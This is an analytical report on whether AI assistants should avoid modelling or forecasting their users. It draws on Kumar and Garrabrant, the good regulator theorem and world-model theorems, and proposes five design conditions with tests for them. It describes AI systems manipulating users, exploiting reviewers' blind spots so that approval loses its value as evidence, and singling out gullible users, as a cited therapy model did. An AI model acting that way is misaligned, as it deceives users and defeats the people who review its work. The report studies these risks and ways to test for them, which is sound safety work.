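In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant advise caution about advanced AI systems that use "human models", meaning learned models of what people value, approve of or do. One of their worries is manipulation. A system with a good psychological model of people can predict their mistakes, what they will overlook and how they will respond to the system. Kumar and Garrabrant think a small design change or a bug could turn such a system into one that manipulates people.

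Their other main argument is about checking a system's work. Suppose an AI system designs public transport for a new city, and the people who review its designs like them. The designs may be good, or the system may have learned what reviewers like. If half of its designs are good, and reviewers approve 90 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones, the probability that an approved design is good is

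(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

If the system knows what reviewers overlook and gets 80 percent of its bad designs past them, the probability that an approved design is good falls to 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53, and the review is almost worthless. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers, which makes a high score weaker evidence of how well the student knows the subject.

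Even if a system does not model people, its developers may end up accepting a version whose flaws they cannot see, because they keep rejecting and adjusting the versions whose flaws they notice. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure toward hidden flaws to be weaker, because it acts only when developers revise the system, whereas a system that models people can tailor every output to them.

An older proposal on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, goes further. It describes a "behaviorist" AI, named after psychologists such as B. F. Skinner who avoided talking about the inner details of the mind. The AI would understand objects and technology but would represent minds only through an approved list of limited models. Developers might need a reliable way to tell whenever it was modelling a human or anything that humans partly affect, which is nearly everything for an assistant that works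 with people. Arbital calls the restriction very severe, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano commented there that the idea was so unlikely to matter that it wasn't worth thinking about until the urgent problems had run out.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, has given two replies to Garrabrant. The first is that people who judge a system's reasoning as well as its results give it a lot of information about themselves, so a ban on human models would also rule out much of the supervision that could keep it safe. The second is that systems without knowledge of people would struggle with many useful tasks. Shah thinks the amount of modelling needed depends mainly on the task, with physics needing little and marketing a great deal. Garrabrant later put most weight on a different argument, that overseers may find it easier to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people than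 whether it is thinking about people to help them or to manipulate them.

A chatbot cannot benefit from Garrabrant's later argument, because it learned to write from text by people and has to think about people to do its job. Non-predictive collaboration is a narrower restriction that applies only to inferences about the current user and forecasts of them, not to the system's general knowledge of people. The benefit is also narrower. A user's approval would be better evidence of a reply's quality if the system had not fitted the reply to that user's blind spots, but a system trained on human ratings may still have fitted it to the blind spots of people in general.

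### Whether a good regulator must be a model

If dealing well with something requires modelling it, a helper that does not model its user will be a poor helper. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to prove a general claim of this kind. A regulator is anything that acts to keep outcomes steady, such as a thermostat or an airport's control tower. In their setup, the system is in some state s, the regulator takes an action r, and the two together determine an outcome z. The best regulator minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), so that they vary as little as possible.

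Suppose that in some state the best regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. Taking one of them more often and the other less often would make the outcomes more uneven, which lowers the entropy, so this regulator was not the best. All the actions that the best regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and we can drop all but one of them without changing the outcome. The resulting regulator assigns a single action to each state, and Conant and Ashby call a regulator of this kind a model of the system.

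This is a very weak sense of "model", because the regulator may assign the same action to every state. Suppose a tutor's students are either beginners or experts, and one worked example suits both. A tutor who always gives that example is a perfect regulator and counts as a model of the students, although the tutor ignores them. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) objects that the definition applies even to systems that do not use an internal model, so the theorem is no evidence that capable agents need one. Low entropy is also an odd measure of success, since the entropy is zero when a tutor's students always fail.

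The title claims too much as well. The theorem covers only the simplest of the best regulators, and Conant and Ashby concede that others may be equally successful but "unnecessarily complex". The essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* says that the title and summary may be the most misleading its author has seen on a mathematics paper. According to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, more than 1,700 works have cited Conant and Ashby's paper, yet people still debate whether it shows what its title says. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) uses a different notion of "model" to prove a version that covers every good regulator, but this model may also be trivial.

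Conant and Ashby also distinguish regulators that respond to errors from regulators that respond to causes, using a cow as their example. A centre in the cow's brain makes its body produce more heat once its blood has cooled, but nerves in its skin also detect cold air, so the cow begins to warm itself before its blood cools. A regulator that responds only to errors can never be perfect, because something must go wrong before it acts. The same is true of a collaborator that only waits for corrections. If it asks a question first, it can learn about the cause in advance, as the cow does through its skin, without forecasting anything.

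### Whether a general agent must contain a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result in *General agents contain world models*. They define a world model as an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the environment moves to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. Unlike Conant and Ashby's mapping, this is a prediction in the ordinary sense.

They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that its probabilities never change, that the agent can get from any state to any other and has at least two actions, and that it always sees the current state. The agent receives a goal and acts on it without randomness. A goal is a sequence of steps or a choice between such sequences, and its depth n is the number of steps. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Anyone who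 can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate each P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.15 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 21, and at most 0.05 at depth 201.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a machine sometimes gives out a ticket when the agent presses a button, and the agent will press it 100 times. Before it starts, the agent bets on how many tickets it will get by raising its left hand for at most k or its right hand for more than k. A capable agent picks the more likely bet. As k rises from 0 to 100, it switches from right to left near the typical number of tickets, so a switch at about 30 implies that the probability of a ticket is about 0.3.

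Agents that pursue only immediate goals are exempt. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve straight after its first action, its choices don't narrow down any single probability. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. If it picks A over B, A may work 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent, or both may work equally often, at any rate.

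Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem shows the information is in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also tested the method for extracting a world model on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions. At depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 to 0.034 as the agents' training data grew from 500 to 10,000 steps, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. These agents had explicit world models from the start, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that agents need one.

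*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The result still holds for agents that act partly at random, as long as δ is below one half, and for agents that cannot see the environment's true state, as long as their goals are about that state. If the goals are only about what the agent observes, even the best agent may not need to know the hidden world. For example, when every state looks the same, the best way to act does not depend on how the states change.

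### When the environment includes a person

In a conversation, the system's action is its reply r, and the next state includes the user's next message u. The transition probability is p(u | c, r), which is a forecast of that message. If the theorem applied, a system that could reliably bring about any chosen sequence of reactions, such as agreeing, then buying something, then coming back the next day, would have to contain such a forecast.

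The theorem doesn't strictly apply to conversations. People remember what they are told, so a conversation cannot return to an earlier state, and people also change as they learn. It would still be surprising if a system could steer people over many turns without any expectation of how they would react, though the theorem supports this conclusion only by analogy.

The theorem gives no reason to expect a forecast of the user in a system whose goals do not concern the user. Richens and colleagues can recover the probability of a particular transition only if the agent is good at goals about that transition. Whether a letter states the date of purchase depends on the system's own edits, so a system could be excellent at such goals without being able to predict the person it is writing for. Cifuentes's result suggests a similar distinction between goals about the user's mind and goals about the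 text. But "the user says they feel reassured" is also a goal about text, and a system pursuing it would have to know what makes people say that.

The exemption for immediate goals is a weak basis for building a safe collaborator. A system that always picks the reply most likely to earn a thumbs-up doesn't need exact probabilities, but it must still identify which of two replies this user is more likely to approve, and that is enough for manipulation. Williams and colleagues trained a therapy model that learned to single out gullible users even though each conversation lasted only one exchange.

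### The objection from language

Understanding what people say requires going beyond what they state. Suppose someone at dinner says, "can you pass me that?" Taken literally, the question is about the listener's abilities and names no object. The listener concludes that the speaker wants the salt, which is an inference about the user in the sense used so far. A collaborator that made no such inferences could not act on requests like this.

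Convention accounts for part of this. "Can you" is such a common way to make a request that a listener can treat it as one by rule. "That" is harder, because the listener has to choose among the things on the table. If m is a possible meaning, then

p(m | words, situation) ∝ p(m | situation) × p(words | m, situation)

which has the same form as the inference from a writer's spelling to their nationality. The first factor depends on knowing what people tend to want when the soup has just arrived.

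The objection defeats any version of non-predictive collaboration that forbids all inference about the speaker or all general knowledge of people. Kumar and Garrabrant concede something similar when they write that it is hard to see how a machine could turn a vaguely worded task into a correct specification without modelling humans. But the objection does not apply to a version that lets the system work out what a message means and forbids it to conclude what sort of person sent it or what they will do next. The listener can pass the salt without knowing whether the speaker is impatient or expects a thank-you.

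Interpreting a message is not sharply separate from modelling its writer, since the meaning of words can depend on who uses them. The "first floor" is at street level for most Americans and one flight up for Britons. If someone has written "colour" earlier, an ideal reader will infer that the writer is British and lean towards the British meaning. A system that is not allowed to make that inference has to ask which floor is meant, or write "one floor above street level" and see whether the person objects.

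One way to distinguish interpreting a message from drawing conclusions about the person is to ask whether the speaker could confirm the conclusion as what they meant. They could do so if asked "One flight up?", whereas "Are you British?" is a question about them. With this amendment, the working definition also allows contributions to depend on what the person meant.

The system also has to choose words the person will understand, which takes some expectation about how they will read them. This expectation can apply to any reader of the language. If the person doesn't understand a phrase, the two can repair it together and add it to their common ground, as the students describing abstract shapes did.

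### Five conditions, with tests and costs

The following five conditions are this report's own synthesis of the arguments and experiments described so far. No published work proposes them as a set.

The first condition is that the system uses only what the person has put on the record. This includes what they have said and done in the conversation, what they meant by it, anything they have agreed to let the system save, and agreements such as the assurance that team reasoning requires.

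To test this, researchers can swap the user's identity. They keep the request and the relevant facts the same, change the name, e-mail address, spelling or hobbies, and compare the replies. The swap should leave the topic alone, because topic by itself can change a model's advice. Small effects take a lot of data to detect. If some feature, such as a recommendation to see a lawyer, appears in about half of the replies, then an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of five percentage points at the usual level of significance takes about

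16 × 0.25 / 0.05² = 1,600

replies for each version, where 0.25 is the variance of a feature that appears half the time.

The wording floor offers a second test. Researchers train one classifier to guess an unstated trait from the word counts of the user's messages, and another to guess it from the system's replies. If the second classifier is right more often, the system has probably added a conclusion of its own. For example, it may have answered a question about a "hook turn" by quoting the road rules of Victoria, the state that includes Melbourne.

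A minor drawback of the condition is that the British cyclist may have to say which currency to use. A much more serious one is that the system could not respond to a danger the user hasn't stated. Someone who mentions giving away their belongings and writing to old friends may be thinking of suicide without having said so. A system that followed the condition strictly would treat this only as a question about donating things and recommend a charity shop. Few people would accept that, so developers would have to make exceptions for danger, and a system that can apply those exceptions must be able to draw the inferences the condition forbids.

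The second condition is that the system chooses its contributions by the criteria of the task rather than by predicting the user. It picks the reply r that maximizes some score Q(r, task, record), such as whether code passes its tests or an essay's argument holds. This preserves much of the independent check that Kumar and Garrabrant want, since the user's expected approval plays no part in the choice. Empower, the code-completion method, would fail this condition because it predicts the programmer.

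A simple test is to present the same draft once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and check that the system assesses it the same way. Researchers who can see the system's activations can also remove an inferred belief, such as "this user wants validation", and check whether the assessment changes. If it does, the belief was affecting the assessment. Removing the belief is a fairer test than strengthening it, because a strong enough push can change almost any reply.

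Success at many tasks can't be judged apart from the person. The best birthday present depends on who receives it, and consoling somebody well depends on how they take it. For such tasks, the system could only offer several options and let the person choose. Even where independent criteria exist, they are hard to write down. Kumar and Garrabrant note that explicit objectives usually leave out things people care about, and that if developers learn Q from human ratings, it reproduces the raters' blind spots.

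The third condition is that the system asks instead of guessing. It could ask whenever the record allows two readings that would lead to substantially different work. It cannot use the value-of-information formula to decide when to ask, because that formula forecasts the user's answer. Researchers can test this condition by removing a necessary detail, such as the user's country, from requests and then editing the model's belief about that detail, for instance towards "lives in France". If the system stops asking and quotes prices in euros, it asks only when it is unsure of its guess.

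Questions take up people's time. In the tea-or-coffee example, a robot that still asked after three clues would lose 0.1 every morning. Some people also cannot answer, because they have not decided or don't know the options. A provisional draft with gaps for the missing details takes less time, because the person can correct it instead of answering questions. But the system then responds to errors, as the cow's brain does, and a tired user will miss some of them.

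The fourth condition applies to systems that remember users between conversations. They should keep any profile in sentences that the user can read, correct and delete, and should carry over nothing else about the user. To test this, researchers can delete an entry, repeat a request, and check that the reply is like one to a user who never supplied the information. They can also train probes for traits that the profile does not mention and score the probes against the wording floor. If a probe beats the floor, and removing the information it detects from the activations changes the reply, the system has a second profile that the user cannot see.

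The second half of this test requires access to a model's activations, so outsiders cannot run it on most leading chatbots. The test can also give false alarms, because editing one belief often disturbs others, as Holmov and colleagues found. Users who can read their profile still cannot tell from it how it will affect the replies, as with the one-line entries in Claude's memory. They would also have to maintain the profile, and many would not.

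The fifth condition is that the system follows fixed conventions when the record does not settle a choice. It might always start explanations at the same level, use the same units unless told otherwise, and announce any change of plan. The user can then learn what to expect. To test this, researchers can create two conversations that establish the same facts in different ways, one perhaps cheerful and the other curt, and check that the system's defaults are the same in both.

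If a convention suits 80 percent of users and a system that guesses would suit 90 percent, guessing serves more people. But a system that guesses from stereotypes is most often wrong about people who do not fit them, such as a woman whose hobbies the model associates with men, and she may never learn why the answers she gets are odd. When a convention does not suit a user, they can see the problem and need to override it only once. Developers also have to choose the convention, and if they choose the one that past users liked best, they have made the prediction in advance, as with the template that puts the stopping condition first.

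### Drafting a complaint letter

Suppose a user writes: "The washing machine I got in March has packed in again, thats twice now, and the shop says its not there problem. Can you help me write to them? Ive got three kids and the washing is piling up." The message includes the machine, the month of purchase, two breakdowns, the shop's refusal and the children, but not the country, the remedy the user wants, or the user's sex, education or mood.

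A system that is allowed to make inferences about the user, forecast outcomes and choose by those forecasts might conclude that the writer is an angry British mother with little schooling. Suppose it forecasts that a fierce letter has an 80 percent chance of pleasing her and a 30 percent chance of getting the shop to pay, while a calm letter has a 60 percent chance of pleasing her and a 50 percent chance of getting the shop to pay. If V, the system's score for outcomes, rewards approval, it writes the fierce letter. If V rewards a working washing machine, it writes the calm one, and it may also keep its advice short because it expects her to stop reading. With a good V, this could be the most useful design. But it is also the design in which the writer's satisfaction is the weakest evidence of how good the letter is, and training on thumbs-up ratings would push it towards the V that rewards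 approval.

Another design lets the system make inferences about the user and forecast what they will do, but not use those forecasts to choose its current response. It may predict that the writer will ask what to do if the shop refuses again and prepare an answer, without letting this affect the letter. The writer then gets a faster second reply. Verifying that a single network kept the forecast from affecting the letter would be difficult, since developers would have to find the forecast, remove it and confirm that the letter stayed the same.

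If the design allows only inference, the collaborator writes in simple sentences and cites British consumer law, because "packed in" is a British expression. But people in Ireland use it too, and Irish law is different. Citing the wrong country's law weakens the letter, and the user is unlikely to notice. Someone who asks for help because they find writing hard would also get a plainer letter than a confident writer would, much as Zhou and colleagues found for requests with weaker vocabulary.

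A system designed to allow none of the three still has to interpret the message. It reads "packed in" as "stopped working", "them" as the shop and "there" as "their". It writes the letter in the usual form of a complaint, with the facts in date order, the remedy and a deadline for a reply. It leaves blanks for the remedy and the exact date of purchase, and asks which country the shop is in. The conversation mentions the children, but the letter goes to a stranger, so the system includes them only if the user agrees that they help the case. This gives the user more to do while the washing piles up. They may not know which remedy they are entitled to, and the system cannot tell them until they name the country.

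Even the last design needs some ability to predict people, because it must have some idea of how shops respond to letters. The working definition allows this, since it restricts only conclusions about the user. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about manipulation still applies, because what a system knows about persuading a shop might also help it persuade the writer.

An identity swap would show whether the last design keeps to its restrictions. Researchers would correct the spelling in the user's message, replace "packed in" with "broken down", keep the facts the same, and generate many letters from each version. If the letters from the corrected message cite a different country's law or use a richer vocabulary, the system has drawn conclusions from how the person writes.
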